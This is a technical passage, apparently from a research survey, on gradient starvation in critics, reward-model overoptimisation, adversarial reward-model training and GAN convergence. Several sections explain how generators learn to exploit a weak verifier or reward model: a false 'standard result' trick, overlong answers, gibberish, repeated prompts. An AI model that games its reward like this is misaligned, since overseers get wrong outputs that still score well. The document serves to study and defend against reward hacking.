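Equivalently, the odds for the rare feature are at most the odds for the common feature raised to the power $q$. Suppose the rare feature appears in 10% of the examples, so $q=0.1$, and training stops at 99% confidence on the common feature, or odds of 99 to 1. The odds for the rare feature are then at most $99^{0.1}\approx1.6$ to 1, or 61% confidence. Continuing training to 99.99% raises this limit only to 72%. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and makes strong assumptions about the data and the starting parameters.

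Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. A standard deep network trained on these pictures correctly classified 100% of them and of test pictures altered in the same way. On unaltered test pictures its accuracy was 43.2%, which is worse than chance. The training pictures still showed the animals' own features, such as whiskers, but the network's decisions followed the brightness. The network may still have learned something about the animals, because a strong response to brightness could have outweighed a weak response to whiskers.

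### A worked example with two features

Suppose a discriminator sees two numbers for each maths solution, $x_1$ for its length and $x_2$ for the validity of its algebra. It computes the logit $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Let $y$ be +1 for a human solution and −1 for a generated one. The margin $m=ys$ is positive when the discriminator is right, and larger when it is more confident. The cross-entropy loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and a step of gradient descent changes $w_2$ in proportion to

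$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\;y\,x_2.$$

The fraction is the example's weight, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero. Once the discriminator reaches a margin of 5 using length, the weight falls to about 0.0067, so it learns about algebra roughly 75 times more slowly than at the start, even though the algebra is just as informative.

The more prominent length is, the less the discriminator learns about algebra before this point. Suppose human solutions have $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, generated ones have −3 and −1, and both weights start at zero. Each step then changes $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$. When the total margin reaches 5, 4.5 of it comes from length and 0.5 from algebra. If the discriminator had seen only the algebra, it would have reached a margin of 2.6 in the same training time.

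### When the loss is permanent

Slow learning might not matter if the network caught up eventually. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, therefore define the term by where training ends. They treat a very wide network as approximately linear in its parameters and split its behaviour into independent directions, which they call features. These are mathematical directions and need not match anything a person would name, such as length. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and the fully trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

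$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

that is, if making feature $i$ stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens under cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength are slightly mixed together in the same examples. Their loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and the proof uses approximations that hold when the mixing and the penalty are small.

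The paper also shows the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that separates two groups of points on a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. When a small shift removed that overlap, the network ignored the vertical coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

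Both teams suggest that starvation may also help explain why neural networks generalise well, because a network that ignores rare features also ignores much of the noise in its data. That benefit depends on new data resembling the training data, but in adversarial training the generator keeps changing its outputs.

### Other uses of the phrase

Arjovsky and Bottou use the term "vanishing gradients" when a GAN generator gets almost no gradient from a near-perfect discriminator, though such a generator is also starved in a loose sense. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "gradient starvation" for groups of outputs that all get the same reward, from which GRPO learns nothing. In one of their runs on school maths problems, 69% of the groups of four had identical rewards. Training with groups of eight instead raised the average test accuracy from 28.4%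 to 81.7%, but larger groups would not help a critic that ignores algebra.

Only the failure to learn features is gradient starvation in the original sense, and it can occur without the other two problems. For example, a critic that scores solutions by length may still give very different rewards within a group. A rule that checks answers exactly has no features to learn, but it can still give every solution in a group the same reward.

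The term "gradient starvation" is still spreading. *ReSPO* (2026) applies it to good outputs that have become so improbable that their updates almost vanish. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) stays closer to the original meaning and uses it for cases where common, easy words dominate training before the model learns the rarer words that determine what a text means.

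### What a starved critic would do to a generator

The discriminator in the worked example gets 4.5 of its margin from length and 0.5 from algebra. It gives a short solution with invalid algebra a score of 0.007. Correcting only the algebra raises the score to 0.018, while only lengthening the solution raises it to 0.98. The generator therefore learns to write longer solutions. A test on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem, because the human solutions in those pairs are also long and the generated ones short, so the discriminator gets every pair right.

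In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) found that critics that were good at telling two models' responses apart were less good at choosing among one model's responses. They trained simple critics to distinguish GPT-5.1's responses from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, using eight features that included length, topic and ratings of helpfulness. One critic handled responses written for adults and the other handled responses written for children. On held-out data, the critics ranked a random GPT-5.1 response above a random one from the smaller model 83% and 91% of the time. The critics then chose the best of 16 responses from the smaller model. A judge model preferred their choice to another of the 16 in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Gradient starvation is one possible reason, but Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16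 responses were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The closest thing to a direct report of gradient starvation in adversarial training is a short passage in *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained a generator to write the reasoning that leads to a given answer, and a critic to tell this reasoning from a real model's. The first critic, which was smaller than the generator, learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang concluded that the critic must be at least as large as the generator. The result is consistent with gradient starvation, but Wang gives no figures for the failed critic and does not identify the shortcuts. The critic might also have been too small to recognise good reasoning at all, in which case a stronger gradient would not have helped.

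Larger networks can also suffer from gradient starvation. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on artificial data in which several features, some simple and some complex, each predicted the label perfectly. Even networks wide enough to use every feature relied only on the simplest. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. A large language model may do better as a critic because it can represent many complex features before this training starts, but these experiments did not test that.

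### Can co-training cure it?

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) argues that co-training can make shortcuts stop working. Once the generator matches the length of the reference answers, the discriminator can no longer use length to tell generated answers from reference answers and has to find another feature. The worked example supports this. When the generator produces a long solution with invalid algebra, the discriminator wrongly gives it a score of 0.98. That error has a weight of 0.98 in the discriminator's next update, compared with 0.0067 for an example it classifies correctly with a margin of 5.

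Bou and colleagues trained language models against a judge whose only task was to tell reference answers from generated ones. They kept the generator the same and varied the judge's size, and larger judges gave better rewards. On a number puzzle in which the generator edits a small program, a 32-billion-parameter judge led to higher accuracy after 4,000 steps than training on exact correctness did, though the runs with judges lasted longer than the comparison runs.

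The puzzle and the two other tasks with checkable answers leave little room for style, so a critic is less likely to fall for a stylistic shortcut on them. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals, where style matters much more. Scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts written by leading language models, but a generator could achieve that resemblance partly through style.

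No published study appears to have measured gradient starvation inside a critic while it trained against a generator, so its role in adversarial training remains an inference. In related work on GANs, *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves that even successful training does not guarantee that the discriminator's features vary across real data. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021) suggests that a discriminator may focus on some features and ignore the rest, and it mixes the features randomly to make the prominent ones less dominant. Neither paper shows that one feature stopped the discriminator from learning another.

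The measurement seems feasible. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tracked the gradients reaching separate parts of a network that combined several kinds of data. The dominant kind quickly reduced the shared loss, and the gradient for images, the weaker kind, faded early. The same method could track the gradients for a critic's features during co-training.

There is much more evidence that critics use shortcuts. Liu, Miao and colleagues report in *DynaCF* (2026) that reward models trained on preferences often rely on superficial cues, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists verbosity, tone and sycophancy among these cues. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), formatting such as bold type accounted for most of the structural difference between two models' outputs on maths problems. But shortcuts can have causes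 other than gradient starvation. If the people who supplied the preferences liked long answers, a reward model that learned every feature perfectly would still reward length.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the logits:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\log(1+e^{-y_is_i})+\frac{c}{2}\sum_i s_i^2.$$

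Here $s_i$ is the logit for example $i$, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the network can keep lowering it by relying more on its strongest feature. With the penalty, the best margin $m$ for each example satisfies $1/(1+e^m)=cm$, which gives about 1.6 for $c=0.1$. If length gives one solution a margin of 5 and another a margin of 0.5, training pushes the first down and the second up. Changing the weight on length cannot do both, so the network has to use other features. Pezeshki and colleagues show that, in their linear approximation, the penalty removes the interaction between features entirely.

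The penalty would not help the discriminator in the worked example, because length and algebra always occur in the same proportion and every update still changes $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$. But it would keep the discriminator's scores away from 0 and 1. At a margin of 1.6, a generated solution scores about 0.16, which leaves the generator a larger gradient under the saturating loss.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. One task used handwritten digits in two colours. Colour agreed with the label for 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test set. Another was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training data. A third used small photographs of ten kinds of object, altered slightly to mislead the network.

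| Test | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| Hair colour, average | 94.61% | 91.64% |
| Altered photographs | 30.1% | 67.7% |

The digit network still learned colour when trained with spectral decoupling. With the digits removed and only the colour left, both networks were right 9.4% of the time. The network trained with the penalty was less confident about colour, so the shape of a digit could outweigh it.

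These gains came with a lot of tuning. For the digits, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test pictures, which would not be possible with an unknown shortcut. They caution against treating the result as more than a probe. For hair colour, they used a variant that pulls the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero and has four settings to tune. Group DRO, which needs to know the groups in advance, did better on the worst group, at 87.78%.

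Other studies found similar results. In *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), the variant with a chosen target raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over weight decay on images with an artificial dominant feature, but only after extensive tuning. The simple penalty brought no benefit. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) reports a large improvement when a misleading cue matched every training label, but cautions that more complex cues would probably be harder to handle. All of these tests used fixed datasets. A critic in co-training faces new shortcuts as the generator changes, and a penalty tuned for one shortcut may not suit the next.

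## What happens when the critic is too weak?

A weak critic can do well on a test that measures its errors on existing outputs, but training changes the outputs. If some wrong answers earn high scores, the generator learns to write more of them, and scoring errors that were rare during the test become common.

### How a 1% error can take over

Suppose a generator solves 60% of its maths problems correctly, and a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 1% of incorrect ones. The verifier then accepts 57.4% of all solutions, and 99.3% of those are correct. It misjudges only 3.4% of solutions overall, so it would make a good filter.

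Whether the verifier is suitable for training the generator depends on why it accepts 1% of incorrect solutions. If it errs at random, the generator can't exploit its errors. A correct solution earns 0.95 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.01, so the generator learns to produce correct solutions. But suppose the verifier accepts any solution that passes off a false step as "a standard result", and that all the wrongly accepted solutions do this. They make up only 0.4% of the generator's output, but the trick works on every problem and so always earns 1, while the generator's other attempts earn 0.57 on average. Getting better at maths would not remove the incentive to use the trick, because a generator that solved every problem correctly would still earn only 0.95 on average unless it also learned which correct solutions the verifier rejects.

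The table shows where training would end for a simple generator that can only choose how often to use the trick. Without a KL penalty, the verifier ends up accepting every output, and none of them are correct.

| KL penalty $\lambda$ | Solutions using the trick | Solutions the verifier accepts | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 58% | 60% |
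| 0.1 | 22% | 67% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 98% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but its error rate on the generator's solutions rises from 3.4% to 100%.

Even before training, on problems so hard that the generator solves only one in 1,000, about 91% of the solutions that this verifier accepts are wrong. Published accuracy may not reveal this because, as Razin and colleagues point out, benchmarks often test reward models on outputs unlike those of the generator being trained.

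### Gao's curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a generator can raise a reward model's score before ground-truth quality starts to fall. Human grading would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a generator against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

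They measured the amount of optimisation by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the generator before optimisation. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs therefore gives about 5.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The gold scores fitted these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

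Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster early gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak:

| Method | Distance $d$ at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | 4 times that of the peak |
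| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $e^2\approx7.4$ times that of the peak |

For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which means choosing the best of about 150 outputs. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, reinforcement learning peaks at $d\approx4.5$, or about 20 nats, and loses its whole gain at about 148 nats.

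Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

As the proxy grew, $\beta$ fell roughly logarithmically, while the $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 more than doubles the distance at which the gain peaks, from $d\approx4.5$ to $d\approx10.3$, and raises the peak gain from 1.8 to 3.1. The size of the generator mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

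Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the gold score then rises half as much as the proxy's score, so the generator improves less than it seems to but never gets worse.

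The same curve appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a generator directly on preferences, and uses GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for ground truth. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

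### Too little capacity or too little data

A critic may be too small to represent the difference between good and bad outputs, or its training data may lack the examples needed to learn it. Gao and colleagues' results on proxy size show the effect of capacity, but they also found that larger proxies could not make up for very little data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times brought no gain.

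Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ outputs is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Only a share $p$ of the compared outputs will suit any given problem, so the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. With $p=1\%$, raising $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises this limit from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data buys less than half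 as much again.

A separate argument limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$. In their model, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data and its average score equals the true average, so a larger $K$ would be useless but harmless. The decline in Gao's curves requires a proxy that systematically overrates some outputs it has not seen.

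Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The researchers selected or reweighted finished outputs and did not train a generator.

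A critic can learn the wrong distinction even from a large dataset. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue that a critic learns to recognise the expert's style if every expert solution is labelled "good" and every generated one "bad". They therefore expand the good examples with generated solutions that reach the expert's answer, and the bad examples with expert solutions that contain deliberate errors, so that style alone no longer separates the two groups.

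Even then, the critic was reliable only for some judgements. When it gave one score at the end of each solution, a 7-billion-parameter generator reached 85.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 70.1% for a model that imitated the expert solutions. When the critic scored every token, accuracy was 38.4%. One likely reason is that the critic has to score early tokens before seeing where the reasoning leads. On a set of medical questions, however, scoring every token did about as well as the alternatives.

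### Too few updates

A critic that was good enough at the start can become too weak because the generator changes. Suppose each generator step multiplies the odds of using the "standard result" trick by 1.5. The share of solutions that use it grows from 0.4% to 3% in five steps and to 93% in 20. A verifier retrained after five steps trains on a few examples of the trick among mostly honest solutions, but one retrained after 20 steps has few honest solutions left to train on.

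*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) compares a fixed critic with one that is kept up to date. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. In the paper's method, generative adversarial distillation, the student is the generator, and the critic is a discriminator that learns to score the teacher's response above the student's for the same prompt. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set.

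To test a fixed discriminator, Ye and colleagues froze the student after a warm-up, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes through the data, then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They report that a discriminator that kept training alongside the student stayed stable for thousands of steps. But the fixed discriminator had trained against only one version of the student, so narrow training data may have weakened it, in addition to its falling out of date as the student changed.

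Co-training did not completely stop answers from growing. The average answer of a 14-billion-parameter student rose from 322 to 439 tokens. Ye and colleagues also rejected checkpoints with answers of unacceptable length when choosing which to report, so the growth during training may have been larger than the final models show.

Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator instead of one its own size lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, as graded by GPT-4o. Warming up only the student, so that the discriminator started out behind, did more harm. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 that student reached through plain imitation.

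A critic that is updated frequently can also forget failures it used to detect. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student whose typical failure changes from inventing facts to refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on the latest responses no longer gets examples of invented facts, and the student can return to inventing them. In the paper's experiments with the same distillation method, such a discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance six times, meaning that it scored the student above the teacher more often than not. Mixing stored comparisons into its training reduced the number of these drops to one and improved the students' results by 1 to 2 percentage points.

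### Retraining in rounds

Updating a reward model at every step would be expensive if people had to supply the labels. Developers instead often work in rounds: they collect preferences on the latest generator's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the generator again. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If $k$ short rounds cover a total distance $d$, each continuing from the last, and the constants stay the same, the gold score rises by an extra

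$$\beta d\log k.$$

Two rounds add $0.69\beta d$, three add $1.10\beta d$ and four add $1.39\beta d$, so each new round helps less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter generator, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

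The best results came from training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds together and restarting the generator from its original version each round. Using only the newest preferences, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. Averaging the reward models from different rounds also worked less well than pooling the data, though it worked better with the larger reward models.

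Wolf and colleagues got the worst results when they started each round from the latest generator, as Gao's formula assumes. The formula describes short rounds, but they trained the generator for 6,000 steps per round, long enough for it to over-optimise in the first round. The generator's outputs also became less varied, which left less variety for training in later rounds. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better critic may therefore fail to correct a generator that has already exploited a worse one.

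### Adversarially trained reward models

Developers can search for a reward model's mistakes before the generator finds them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests this approach but does not implement it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a working method called Adv-RM.

They train an attacking generator against two reward models. Let $R_1$ be the score from the target and $R_2$ the score from the other model. The attacker's reward is

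$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

if $R_1$ is above the target's average score for an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt, and a much lower value otherwise. Here $\lambda$ is a weight, usually above 1, and not the KL coefficient. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes. Bukharin and colleagues keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, and pair each with an ordinary response that the target scores above average. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preferences, with the ordinary response as the preferred one, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

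The attack exposed serious faults in leading reward models, even large ones. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attacks succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively.

Generators could train on the new reward models for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, but their best quality improved only a little, and the method used about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the score hardly reflected the improvement in robustness.

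These gains might not hold under a new optimiser. Bukharin and colleagues used the same algorithm, RLOO, and the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for both the attacks and the later training. The later training maximised the reward model's score without looking for disagreement, which shows that the benefit extends beyond the exact attack, but a different algorithm or a more capable generator could find other faults. Attacks on one reward model also transferred weakly or not at all to the others, which suggests that each has its own faults. The search cannot find a fault that both reward models share, because it depends on their disagreeing.

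### Is a KL penalty or early stopping enough?

If the gold score rises and then falls, developers could stop training at the peak or use a KL penalty to keep the generator from passing it. The evidence partly supports this. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence, whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Adv-RM raised the best quality only slightly, which also suggests that training against an ordinary reward model and stopping at the right time gets most of the benefit.

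It is hard to know when to stop training, because the proxy's score usually keeps rising after quality has peaked. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulated setting, ordinary training reached its best quality after only 50 steps, which they could see because they had a gold model to measure it. Aouad and colleagues' rule gives the rate at which the KL limit should grow with the amount of data, but not the right limit for a particular critic.

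KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much a critic's faults affect the generator. If a generator uses a trick in a share $q$ of its outputs, switching to it completely produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ nats, provided nothing else changes. For the trick in the opening example, that is 5.5 nats, about the same as choosing the best of 700 outputs. Wolf and colleagues' generators moved more than 200 nats. A KL limit that allows that much useful learning would also allow a complete switch to the trick. A limit well below 5.5 nats would prevent the switch, but it would also prevent much of the learning. Ye and colleagues' student exploited its frozen discriminator despite a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

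Early stopping is more practical when people can check some outputs themselves. Someone who reads 100 solutions from the original generator has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the "standard result" trick. Once the trick appears in 22% of solutions, a sample of 100 would contain about 22 examples, though the reader would still have to notice that the result is false.

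## Why do the two players circle instead of settling?

Retraining a critic can remove an exploit, but the generator then adapts to the new critic, and the two models may keep adapting to each other without settling. This can happen even with exact gradients, unlimited data and large enough networks. Following the gradient is a sound way to minimise a single fixed loss, but here each model's update changes the other's loss.

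### The game V = xy

Let $x$ be how much longer a generator's solutions are than human ones, and let $y$ be the critic's penalty on extra length. The value of the game is $V=xy$. The generator changes $x$ to lower $V$, and the critic changes $y$ to raise it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where the solutions have the right length and the critic ignores length.

Suppose the solutions start out too long. The critic raises the penalty, and the solutions get shorter. But the penalty keeps rising while they are too long, so it is largest when they reach the right length, and they keep shrinking until they are too short. The critic then lowers the penalty until it is negative, which rewards length, and the solutions grow again.

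If both players update at the same time with step size $\eta$, the new values are

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x.$$

When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, leaving

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ because it follows the tangent of a circle and so lands slightly outside it. With $\eta=0.1$, the factor is about 1.005, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as at the start. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it. With $\eta=0.01$, the same number of turns around the equilibrium takes 10,000 steps and multiplies the distance by 1.65.

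If the players take turns, the critic responds to the generator's new value, so $y'=y+\eta x'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ then stays constant, and the players move around an ellipse. With $\eta=0.1$, their distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%, but they never reach it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that alternating steps stay bounded as long as the step size is below a limit, which is 2 in this game, and notes that most people who train GANs alternate.

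Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the average position over an alternating run approaches the equilibrium. If the run starts at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium, the average after 1,000 steps of size 0.1 is within about 0.02 of it. With simultaneous steps, even the average diverges. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, extended the result for averages to zero-sum games with limits on the players' choices, provided the equilibrium does not lie on one of those limits. The error falls in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. However, the final model can still be anywhere on the loop.

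### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same circling in a tiny GAN. The real data consist of a single point at 0. The generator always outputs one number, $\theta$, and the discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means "more likely generated". With $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$, the value of the game is

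$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0).$$

The equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$. To see what happens near it, Mescheder and colleagues examine the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the direction and speed of training for each small displacement from the equilibrium:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The real part of the Jacobian's eigenvalues determines whether a displacement from equilibrium shrinks or grows, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Here the eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$. Their real part is zero, so even with infinitely small steps the players circle the equilibrium and $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant. With simultaneous steps of any size, the players spiral outwards, while with alternating steps they follow a stable cycle. Giving the discriminator several steps for each generator step changes the speed of rotation but doesn't bring the players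 closer to equilibrium.

The players circle because nothing corrects the discriminator's slope at the real point. Suppose the generator is perfect, with $\theta=0$, but $\psi$ is not zero. The real and generated points both score 0 whatever $\psi$ is, so the discriminator's loss doesn't depend on $\psi$, but its slope still pushes the generator away from the real point. Real pictures may have the same problem if they form a thin set, because the discriminator can have any slope in directions that lead off the set.

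Mescheder and colleagues checked which methods converge when started near the equilibrium. The results depend on whether the distributions are spread out, like a bell curve, or can be concentrated on thin sets or single points.

| Method | What it changes | Converges if spread out | Converges in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN | Limits the critic's slope | No | No |
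| WGAN-GP | Pulls the critic's slope towards 1 | No | No |
| Instance noise | Adds random noise to real and generated examples | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | Pulls the critic's slope towards 0 | Yes | Yes |

A Wasserstein critic keeps a useful gradient when the distributions don't overlap, but the two players still circle. In the Dirac-GAN, the critic's optimal slope jumps from −1 to 1 as the generator crosses the real point, and a critic that takes a fixed number of gradient steps per generator update cannot track this jump. The non-convergence results assume a fixed number of steps, so training might still converge if the critic were kept exactly optimal.

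### How a gradient penalty adds damping

In the Dirac-GAN, the zero-centred penalty subtracts $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective, so each update also moves $\psi$ towards zero. The eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}.$$

For any positive penalty strength $\gamma$, the eigenvalues have negative real parts and the players spiral inwards, like a pendulum slowed by friction. With $\gamma=0.2$ and very small steps, each lap ends at about 28% of its starting distance from the equilibrium. With $\gamma=1$ the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows convergence, because it keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator barely moves. With $\gamma=10$, the slower eigenvalue is only −0.025, compared with −0.5 at $\gamma=1$.

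For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues apply the penalty to the discriminator's squared slope at either real examples (R1) or generated ones (R2). Their convergence proof assumes that training starts close enough to an equilibrium, that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. On two-dimensional test problems, the penalties gave only slightly better results than ordinary training. The difference was larger for images, where ordinary training quickly collapsed on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on large photographs of faces, while training with R1 remained stable. Modern GAN recipes still use such penalties.

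The smoothness of the critic matters too. Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied a kernel discriminator, which scores a point by its similarity to real and generated points. Very wide neural networks behave in a related way. Let $\sigma$ be the distance over which points count as similar, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on the discriminator's overall size. Training near a real point is stable if the learning rates of the discriminator and generator satisfy

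$$\eta_d<\frac{2}{\lambda},\qquad \eta_g<\lambda\sigma^2,$$

and the generator has not put too much probability on that point. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the generator's learning rate has to stay below 0.1. If the discriminator makes distinctions ten times as fine, the limit falls to 0.001.

Oscillation alone is not a sign of failure. In Becker and colleagues' calculations, most of the settings that converged fast also oscillated on the way. The analysis treats the generated points as free to move anywhere, so it leaves out the limits of a real generator.

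### Would an optimal critic stop the circling?

*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple model in which the real data come from an equal mixture of two bell curves. The generator produces a mixture of the same kind and only has to learn the two centres. The discriminator chooses up to two intervals on the number line to maximise the probability that real data fall inside them minus the probability that generated data do.

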